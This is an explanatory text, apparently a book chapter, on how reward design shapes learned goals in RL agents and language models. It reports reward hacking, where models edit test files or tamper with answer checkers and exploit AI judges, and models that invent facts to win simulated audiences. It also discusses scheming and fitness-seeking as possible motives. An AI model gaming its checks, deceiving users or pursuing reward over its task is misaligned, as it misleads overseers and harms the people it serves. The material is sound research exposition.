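This shaping reward is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. Bansal and colleagues phased it out so that the final reward was the one they wanted. An agent could still keep habits from the early phase, just as the foragers kept farming after wild food returned.

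The researchers also added rewards to influence how the agents played. In the shoot-out, a successful defender received an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because these bonuses made the defending look more realistic.

One agent trained in simulated sumo wrestling later had to stay upright in simulated wind with no opponent. At the weakest wind force, it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had trained alone to walk. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler's balance therefore carried over from sumo. But staying upright had helped it both win and earn the early shaping reward, so the test cannot show which of these it had learned to pursue.

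### Sharing rewards later in training

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 actions for each hero. Berner and colleagues rewarded their agents for progress during the game as well as for winning. Each hero received 5 points for a team victory, lost 1 for dying, and earned 0.006 for each unit of gold. Early in a game, a hero that kept its whole reward therefore earned 6 points for 1,000 gold, more than it received for winning. The value of everything except the final result shrank by 40% every ten minutes, so after half an hour the same gold was worth about 1.3 points.

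The list of rewards includes a penalty of 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, even though the designers wanted heroes to kill enemies. A kill also brought gold and experience, which earned large rewards of their own, and the penalty reduced the total reward for the kill. To find out whether a reward function favours an action, we have to add up the rewards and penalties for all its consequences.

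Berner and colleagues started training with a low team spirit, so that each hero kept most of its own reward, because they found that this gave clearer feedback early on. Suppose a hero does something worth 1 point, and the reward of each of its four teammates varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. At a team spirit of 0.2, the hero keeps 0.84 points, and chance variation in its teammates' rewards adds a standard deviation of 0.08. At full sharing, it keeps 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.4, twice the hero's own contribution. A beginner can therefore learn to fight more easily when team spirit is low.

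Low team spirit also gives heroes a reason to take gold that their teammates could use better. As the schedule raises team spirit, this incentive weakens while each hero's reward for winning stays at 5, so the hero's incentives shift from its own gold towards the team's victory. At full sharing, a hero that earns 1,000 gold early in the game gets 1.2 points for it, and the other four heroes get the rest.

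The final system beat the world champions and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards and rewarded agents only for the result of the game. These agents learned much more slowly, but they still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently. They played the opening less effectively than agents with the full reward, but learned to coordinate fights late in the game. This suggests that the intermediate rewards mainly sped up learning, although the smaller system was much weaker than the champion version. The main system came from a single ten-month training run, so nobody knows how differently a second full-scale run with another schedule might have played.

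### Rewards that evolve to serve winning

DeepMind researchers let a second learning process choose the intermediate rewards for agents they trained to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). A player captures a flag by taking it from the enemy's base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is safe there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

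An agent that received a reward only for the result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Training then worked at two levels:

- Within its lifetime, an agent learned to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards in its own table.
- Across a population of 30 agents, those with poor estimated chances of winning copied the networks and tables of better ones. Small random changes to the copied tables then produced new variants.

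The second level selected tables by how often they led to victory. This applies the earlier idea that the best reward for a limited learner may differ from its designer's aim.

Early in training, the agents received a large reward for picking up the enemy's flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. From early on, the agents waited in the enemy's base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training, they followed their teammates for a while. Towards the end, they defended their own base more, which fits the larger penalty for enemy captures.

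The trained agents beat strong human players. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of humans. After twelve hours of practice, two professional game testers won only 25% of their games against a pair of agents. On one unchanging map, though, the testers learned to win consistently by studying the routes the agents took most often.

Agents that used Quake's standard points as their reward stayed below the level of strong humans. Some of the difference may come from other features of the new agents, such as their more elaborate memory. The contrast with Dota 2 is harder to explain, since agents there learned from results alone. The games, network designs and amounts of training all differed, so we cannot tell from these two studies how much practice an agent needs before it can do without intermediate rewards.

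Evolved rewards make it harder to say what objective the designers specified. Jaderberg and colleagues specified that agents should win and listed the events that could earn reward, but the selection process determined how much reward each event earned. Tagging opponents helped a team win, and agents also came to receive reward for it directly. An agent trained on such rewards may learn to tag opponents even when that no longer helps its team.

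Liu and colleagues used the same approach for two-a-side football. They rewarded players for scoring, for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, and penalised them for conceding. Selection favoured the agents that won. The reward for moving towards the ball soon shrank. The penalty for conceding fell almost to zero and then rose again, as the agents learned first to attack and then to defend.

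The players learned to pass without being rewarded for it. In one test, a player had the ball, with two opponents in front and a teammate to one side. Early in training, it made 0 successful passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, it made 76 and 56, respectively. This is good evidence that passing was instrumental, since it arose as the agents became better at winning and depended on where the teammate stood.

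Rewarding teamwork directly does not necessarily work better. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes a later project in which human-shaped players received several additional rewards meant to encourage coordination. The players moved and controlled the ball about as well as before but played worse overall, and the ball's average speed towards the opposing goal was about 30% lower. The added rewards may have conflicted with each other, and a population of only 16 agents may have been too small to find a good balance among them.

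### What competition itself contributed

These agents had both enormous amounts of practice and opponents that kept improving, and either could account for some of what they learned. To find out which skills depend on an improving opponent, Baker and colleagues could have trained new hiders for just as long against seekers that never improved. If those seekers could only run and chase, the hiders should still learn to build forts but would have no reason to lock ramps away.

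OpenAI researchers compared hide-and-seek with training that rewarded exploration. An agent received more reward for reaching situations it had rarely met before. When situations were defined only by the positions of the boxes, a single agent moved boxes around a lot. As the researchers included more information, such as the boxes' speed and rotation, the agents moved them less. According to OpenAI, these agents' movements looked undirected, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. But the comparison changed the reward as well as removing the opponents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Hide-and-seek rewards hiders for staying out of sight, which directly encourages building shelters, and an agent could have learned to build one against a scripted seeker.

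The number of runs also limits the conclusions. The 30 Capture the Flag agents copied each other's networks and rewards, so they are not 30 independent repetitions. Bansal and colleagues saw different runs of the same contest produce different styles of fighting. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

Jaderberg and colleagues could also predict facts about the game from an agent's internal activity, such as whether both flags were away from their bases. This shows that the network held information about the flags, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve with it. In ordinary play, an agent that seeks victory and one that seeks tags will often do the same thing. Their behavior should differ when their team is five captures ahead with ten seconds left, because another tag cannot affect the result but still earns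 reward under the agent's own table.

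## Tests of which goal an agent has learned

To find out whether a Capture the Flag agent seeks victory or tags, an experimenter has to put it in a new situation where the two goals would lead to different behavior. Researchers have run such tests mostly on agents that learned alone, in mazes and simple video games.

High reward in training doesn't show which goal an agent has learned, because an agent pursuing a different goal may have scored just as well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two sets of network weights can perform equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Which set an agent learns depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and learning algorithm to pick up some patterns more easily than others.

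Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent still has the skills to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but not that its network represents the goal the agent pursues instead.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid to distinguish agents with a wrong goal from agents that had lost their skill. They compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square, averaged over the possible squares, with how likely it would be under policies with no target. The resulting probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 both for a policy that found the goal wherever it was and for one that walked to where the goal used to be. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds,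 where researchers have to judge from what the agent does.

### Coins, keys and shields

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually without the coin. They missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they were still responding to it to some extent.

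An agent that had learned to run right would behave this way, but so would one that had learned to run to the wall. To find out which goal the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. They also examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall and hardly changed when the researchers added or removed a coin. The policy had therefore learned to run right, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall rather than the coin.

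Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A little variety was not enough in another experiment, in which agents learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

In the same study, an agent came to treat a resource as a goal. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in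 a corner of the screen.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two types of maze to show why training did not reveal which goal the agent had learned. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests, because both collect three keys and open three chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are useless. If collecting those seven takes 70 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that does so before opening its last chest cuts the value of that chest from 1 to about 0.49.

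Designers sometimes put a similar confusion into the reward itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. OpenAI Five's reward for gold is an example. A hero that hoarded gold it could never spend would have been following its specified objective, whereas the key collector was departing from its own, which gave no reward for keys.

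Shah and colleagues also found an agent that kept seeking a means of defence after it had stopped being useful. Their agent received +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes still collected shields when it could have been collecting apples, though it did not ignore apples altogether. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they collected shields no faster than a random agent once the monsters were gone.

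The monsters were part of the environment and did not learn, but the result suggests how competition might have a lasting effect on an agent's goals. If rivals are present throughout training, an agent never learns whether its defences are worth having when there are no rivals.

Another of their experiments resembles the collapse of the apple commons, but with only one agent. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. Early in training, it was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, earned almost no reward for a long time, and eventually learned to leave trees standing when there were six or fewer. Shah and colleagues interpret the destructive phase as the pursuit of a wrong goal, chopping as fast as possible. This experiment is a weaker example than the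 shields, because the agent's slow recovery leaves some doubt about whether it already had the skill to chop sustainably.

### Following a bad guide

One of these agents came from a project that was not looking for goal misgeneralisation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, gaining reward for visiting the correct next sphere and losing reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

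In the test, the agent met a partner that always chose a wrong order. It followed this partner too, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it lost this skill and got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down instead.

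The agent's reward depended only on its own visits, not on whether it followed anybody. Its training also included a separate task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner especially prominent in what the network learned. Either way, the agent relied on another agent because every partner it had met had been reliable. The system's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that agents would learn whom to follow.

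Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, so these examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### What remains of an earlier goal

Most of these agents were trained under a single reward rule. Large projects often change the rule during training, as when the simulated wrestlers lost their bonus for standing up or OpenAI Five's team spirit parameter was raised. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of an old goal after an agent learns a new one.

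Brown and Young's agents saw an image of a small maze containing an object, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), making 12 in all. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

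After training, each agent entered mazes that contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

Nothing in the training of these 108 agents had required a choice between objects, so their choices might have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players. For each agent, every object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent prefers A to B is

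P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points means the agent chooses A about 76% of the time. If B also leads C by 200 points, the agent should choose A over C about 91% of the time. Scores like these cannot describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct. This figure comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent, but consistency alone does not show where their preferences came from.

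Brown and Young compared agents with different training histories and found that some features influenced their preferences much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross later favoured crosses over red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond favoured red and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

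Earlier preferences also survived later training. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed less preference for the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to seek a red object of another shape developed a much weaker preference for crosses when it trained on a red cross. In such cases, reversing the order of the goals could noticeably change the agent's final preferences.

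### A model of how preferences build up

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. In place of a network with 4.8 million weights, the model has ten hidden numbers, and it simulates how training would change them. The numbers determine a value for each colour and shape. An object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its two features, and the probability that the agent goes to the object when it is alone in the maze is

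P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

In each stage, the simulated training changes the hidden numbers in small steps so as to increase

J = P + τh(P)

for the current goal. Here h(P) is the entropy, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to go or not to go, and τ sets how much this randomness counts. Because of the second term, the goal's value stops rising when it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value settles at about 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 81%.

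The features share this value according to a table of similarities that Brown and Young fitted to the agents' choices. A feature's similarity to itself acts as a learning rate, which is 8.88 for the cross, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for the diamond. The similarity between red and the cross is −0.41, so training on one slightly lowers the value of the other. During training on a red cross, the cross gains value in proportion to 8.88 − 0.41 = 8.47 and red in proportion to 4.52 − 0.41 = 4.11. The cross therefore gets about two-thirds of the total.

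A simplified calculation shows how an earlier goal changes the result. It starts every value at zero and continues each stage until the goal's value reaches 1.43:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83, and the cross receives two-thirds of that. The diamond keeps nearly all its value because the second stage contains no diamonds and gives the agent no reason to avoid them.

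In the last row, a red diamond is worth 1.67 and a red cross 1.43. If the calculation is right, an agent that had just finished training on red crosses would still choose a red diamond slightly more often than a red cross. This is a prediction from the fitted numbers, not a measured result, but it shows how an agent can do well on its latest goal while preferring an older one.

The full model predicted the agents' choices from their training histories with an average error of 0.151, using a standard measure of the distance between predicted and observed probabilities. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. Using only the last stage of training gave 0.204, which shows that the earlier stage mattered too. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error only to 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation, although it matters when goals share a feature.

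When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the choices of agents with two stages, with an error of 0.185, about half that of the uniform guess. However, Brown and Young used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained only one agent for each history. The strong effect of shape is probably due to the image-processing network, so agents with a different network might rely on other features.

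These findings make it more plausible that an early bonus could leave the wrestlers with a lasting preference for standing up. That remains a guess, because a wrestler still needs to stand to win, while a maze agent no longer needs diamonds.

### Whether agents seek reward itself

Coins, corners, keys and colours all coincided with reward in training, and agents learned to pursue them even when that was no longer true. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent need not learn to seek reward itself.

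His argument starts with the training update, which strengthens whatever processing in the network led to a rewarded action. If the network recognised an apple and steered towards it, the update strengthens both the recognition and the steering. It strengthens a plan to obtain reward only if such a plan helped produce the action.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that, given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, reliably chooses the reward. If the apple grid had a switch that added 1 to A's score without giving it an apple, an agent that steers towards apples would have no reason to press it, even if it could work out what the switch does. But if it happened to press the switch during training, the update would make it more likely to do so again.

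Turner argues that mathematical proofs that some learning methods reach the best policy do not refute his view. He says these proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive, because they require the agent to try everything, including actions that would destroy it.

Training that selects for reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek it, though a common objection is that it should. Such training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, every update that favoured getting the coin favoured reaching the right-hand wall just as much. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who mostly care about other things.

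How far the argument applies depends on the algorithm. Turner was writing about methods that adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of his claim, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The objection is most convincing for an agent that predicts the reward of each course of action and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, because its designers built the search for reward into how it plans.

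Q-learning, which trained the agents in Pong and Gathering, is harder to classify. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated return, but those estimates are also learned in training. The CoinRun critic assigned high value to the area in front of the wall whether or not a coin was there. An agent that chose its actions by similar estimates would have gone to the wall, even though it was designed to maximise expected reward.

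### What selection can favour

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the selection argument a more careful form in 2025, in what they call the behavioral selection model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that it asks which patterns of processing lead to actions that cause training to keep those same patterns. It describes three kinds that could do well:

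| Kind of pattern | What it aims at | Why training would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence on how the system behaves once in use | It does whatever earns reward |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal that needs power | It earns reward in order to gain influence later |
| Kludge | A collection of things that went along with reward in training | Pursuing them earned reward |

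Suppose apples earn the reward in 90 of 100 training situations, and ringing a bell earns it in the other ten. A policy that seeks only apples succeeds in 90 situations. A policy that seeks reward, and can tell what earns it, succeeds in all 100, so selection favours it over the apple-seeker. But a policy that seeks both apples and bells also succeeds in all 100. Selection can therefore work against a goal that doesn't match the reward, but it doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from a collection of narrower goals that matches the reward equally well.

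In a new situation where pressing a lever earns the reward, an agent that sought reward and understood the lever would press it, while the kludge would look for apples and bells. This is why *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns against inferring a motive from reward hacking alone. A language model that cheats on a coding test might be seeking a high score, or it might have picked up several habits that used to earn one. The post also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out other influences, including what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own aims.

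Language models weaken one part of Turner's original case. An agent that starts with random weights has no concept of reward for an early update to strengthen, but a language model has already learned about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

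Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* names some form of reward-seeking or fitness-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motivation in AI systems. This is a judgement about plausibility, and testing it requires more than watching models do familiar tasks. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues for also examining what happens inside the network and running experiments in which the competing motives would lead to different behaviour.

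### The same hack under different instructions

Experimenters can change how a language model's instructions describe an act while leaving the act and its reward the same. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that changing these descriptions of reward hacking in production training changed what models generalised from the hacking.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model earns reward when its program passes a test, and discovers it can edit the test. If the prompt asks for a working program, rewarding the edit may strengthen a general tendency to cheat. But if the prompt permits the edit, the model is following instructions when it makes it, so the reward may strengthen instruction-following instead.

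*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests this with reinforcement learning. When models began to hack their rewards, they also became more misaligned on separate evaluations, meaning that they behaved in more ways their developers would not want. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such increase. This comparison is not conclusive by itself, because whatever led some runs to discover the hack might also have affected their other behaviour. The effect of the prompts is more informative, since models that learned to hack under prompts that described hacking as acceptable scored about as well on the evaluations as models that had never hacked.

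The researchers also tried to get the same protection by changing the model's beliefs. They trained it on artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even when the researchers argued against it, and described its own hacks more favourably. But the documents did not protect it from the wider misalignment. Training a model to say that an act is acceptable evidently does not have the same effect as permitting the act in the instructions it receives while earning reward.

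*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a hack can depend closely on its prompt. Two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, had to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression, but they could also tamper with the file that checked the answer. When the training prompt included a sentence pointing to this loophole, the models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the hacking almost disappeared. The models had evidently learned to hack under particular instructions, so a similar request from a user might bring the behaviour back. The researchers measured only this hack, so it is unclear whether the models had changed in other ways.

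These experiments support Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on the processing that led to the rewarded action, and that the prompt can change this processing. They do not identify the model's goal, because a model could edit a test file to get a high score, to pass the test or to win the user's approval.

### Agents trained against rivals

None of the agents in these goal tests had trained against an opponent that was also learning. The coin, key and maze agents learned alone. The sphere-visiting agent trained beside a helpful partner, and the shield collector faced monsters that were part of the game. The hide-and-seek agents trained against rivals, but they were retrained under new rewards in their transfer tests.

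Langosco and colleagues note that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into their formal definition. In practice, an agent that has always had an opponent may also become confused without one, and its wandering would not be evidence of its goal. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the opponent and changing what the agent gains by interfering with it.

Suppose that A learns to tag rivals and guard a patch because apples are scarce, and that its training then stops. Two new situations could help to distinguish the goals it might have learned:

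| Goal that A has learned | Apples are unlimited and B is nearby | A's patch is bare and apples grow elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Collect apples | Picks apples and ignores B | Leaves for the other apples |
| Remove rivals | Tags B | Goes wherever it can tag B |
| Hold the patch | Tags B only if B comes close to the patch | Stays on guard |

Brown and Young's method would suit such a test. The experimenter could place A equally far from an apple and a good position for tagging B, repeat the trial 100 times and count A's choices. A would need to have seen both plentiful apples and bare patches during training, or it might not recognise them.

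The same test could show whether a cooperative reward removes rivalry that an agent learned earlier. One group of agents would train first under the rivalrous rule and then under full sharing, while another would train only under full sharing. If the first group tagged B more often in the unlimited orchard, its earlier training would probably be the cause, because both groups would have finished training under the same reward.

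## Language models trained to win

Unlike the agents in the apple games, a language model has tendencies before it competes. Its developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, including advertisements and campaign speeches, and usually train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It already exaggerates or invents facts sometimes, and a competitive reward can change how often it does so.

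These habits give training existing behavior to reinforce. An agent on the apple grid might need hundreds of random attempts to discover an attack. But if a model already invents a product feature in one sales pitch out of a hundred, and customers like it, training can strengthen that behavior straight away.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

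The model wrote two messages for each item. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member read both messages, wrote down some thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The message with more votes won.

One of the two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the winning message and discards the loser. It is a simple relative of reinforcement learning. A basic reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE changes the weights in proportion to

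R × ∇ log π(m | a)

where R is the reward, π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes message *m* about item *a*, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. If the winner receives 1 and the loser 0, only the winner has any effect, and the update is the same as in rejection fine-tuning. With the average reward subtracted, the winner would count as +0.5 and the loser as −0.5, so the model would learn to avoid losing messages as well. El and Zou made only one pass through the winning messages, so their models never faced an opponent that had improved.

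The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages.

After training, El and Zou matched each model against its original version. An untrained model would win 50% of such contests, and the table gives the trained models' wins above that level, in percentage points:

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
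|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.08 | +0.52 | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | +2.41 | +3.04 | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | +5.44 | +7.51 | +2.82 | +2.43 |

A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The next table shows the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change from the original model in brackets:

| Content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
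|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
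| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Many of the relative increases come from small numbers of messages. For example, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, which is an increase from about 9 to 15 misleading pitches out of 1,024. The number of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose more, from about 17 to 49. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts became more popular.

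The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* combines results from two different versions of Llama when it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harmful content.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o flagged only numbers and quantitative claims that did not appear in the source. It would catch one trained model's post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78, but it could miss an invented quotation. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples for four of the measures and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. El and Zou ran each check three times, which shows how consistent the grading was but not how much the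 results would vary if they trained the models again.

Training also made the model's pitches more persuasive to people. In a test with 49 products, people chose pitches from Llama trained with text feedback over the original model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The test doesn't show whether the false claims caused this preference.

### Rivalry or approval

El and Zou describe their result as a harmful effect of competition. The models did learn from contests, but neither message in a pair could affect the other. An agent rewarded for having the most apples can win by pushing its rival into a ditch, whereas a model writing a sales pitch could not make the competing pitch worse and could win only by pleasing the audience more. Its instructions also did not mention a competitor.

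A reward for approval alone would have pushed the models in much the same direction. If each customer's liking for a pitch can be reduced to a score, a higher score makes a pitch more likely both to beat another pitch and to make a sale when shown alone. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing each customer a single pitch and training on the pitches that most customers would buy from. If misrepresentation rose just as much, the contest would not have been necessary for the increase. El and Zou report no such control.

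They also report no control for the effect of fine-tuning itself, such as a model trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair. The results for Qwen's social media posts suggest that this matters. If 1.66% of posts contain an invented figure, then 1 − (1 − 0.0166)², or about 3.3%, of pairs of independent posts will contain at least one. So even if the audience had always chosen the post with the invented figure, only about 3.3% of the winners would have contained one, and a model that copied the winners perfectly would stay at that level. Qwen reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. Noise in the grading could explain the first excess, but the second result is well above the limit. The audience may have liked posts with plenty of numbers, true or false, and a model that learned to include more numbers would also make more of them up. Training may also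 have made the model less careful about its sources.

El and Zou report that approval and deception rose together in eight of ten cases, as we would expect if inventing facts won votes, but they had only three versions of each model to compare in each case. Some results fit this explanation poorly. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57.1% but barely raised its sales. El and Zou then repeated the whole experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With text feedback from this audience, Qwen's win rate in sales contests was 7.75 percentage points above chance, while its misrepresentation rose by only 6.0%. On average across models and methods, populist language rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0% with the new audience, but disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

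The audience's lack of information better explains the harm that did occur. The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description the model had worked from. In one example, the original model did not say what a watch case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote that the case used "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it said the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. A customer who likes silicone cases could not have known that the model had made this up. The customers also never received the product, so they could not return it or leave a bad review.

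### An opponent that looks for mistakes

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model judges another's answers, and its verdicts determine the reward. The model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave the model an opponent that could point out its errors.

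Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model in training soon overtook it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could see when the judge was wrong, but they used those answers only to measure progress.

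In the debate, one network played two roles. As Alice, it solved a problem and explained the solution. As Bob, it read Alice's solution and wrote a critique of no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The two rewards always added to 1, which makes the debate equivalent to a zero-sum game.

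For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob. In another run, they replaced the judge with a program that checked the answers.

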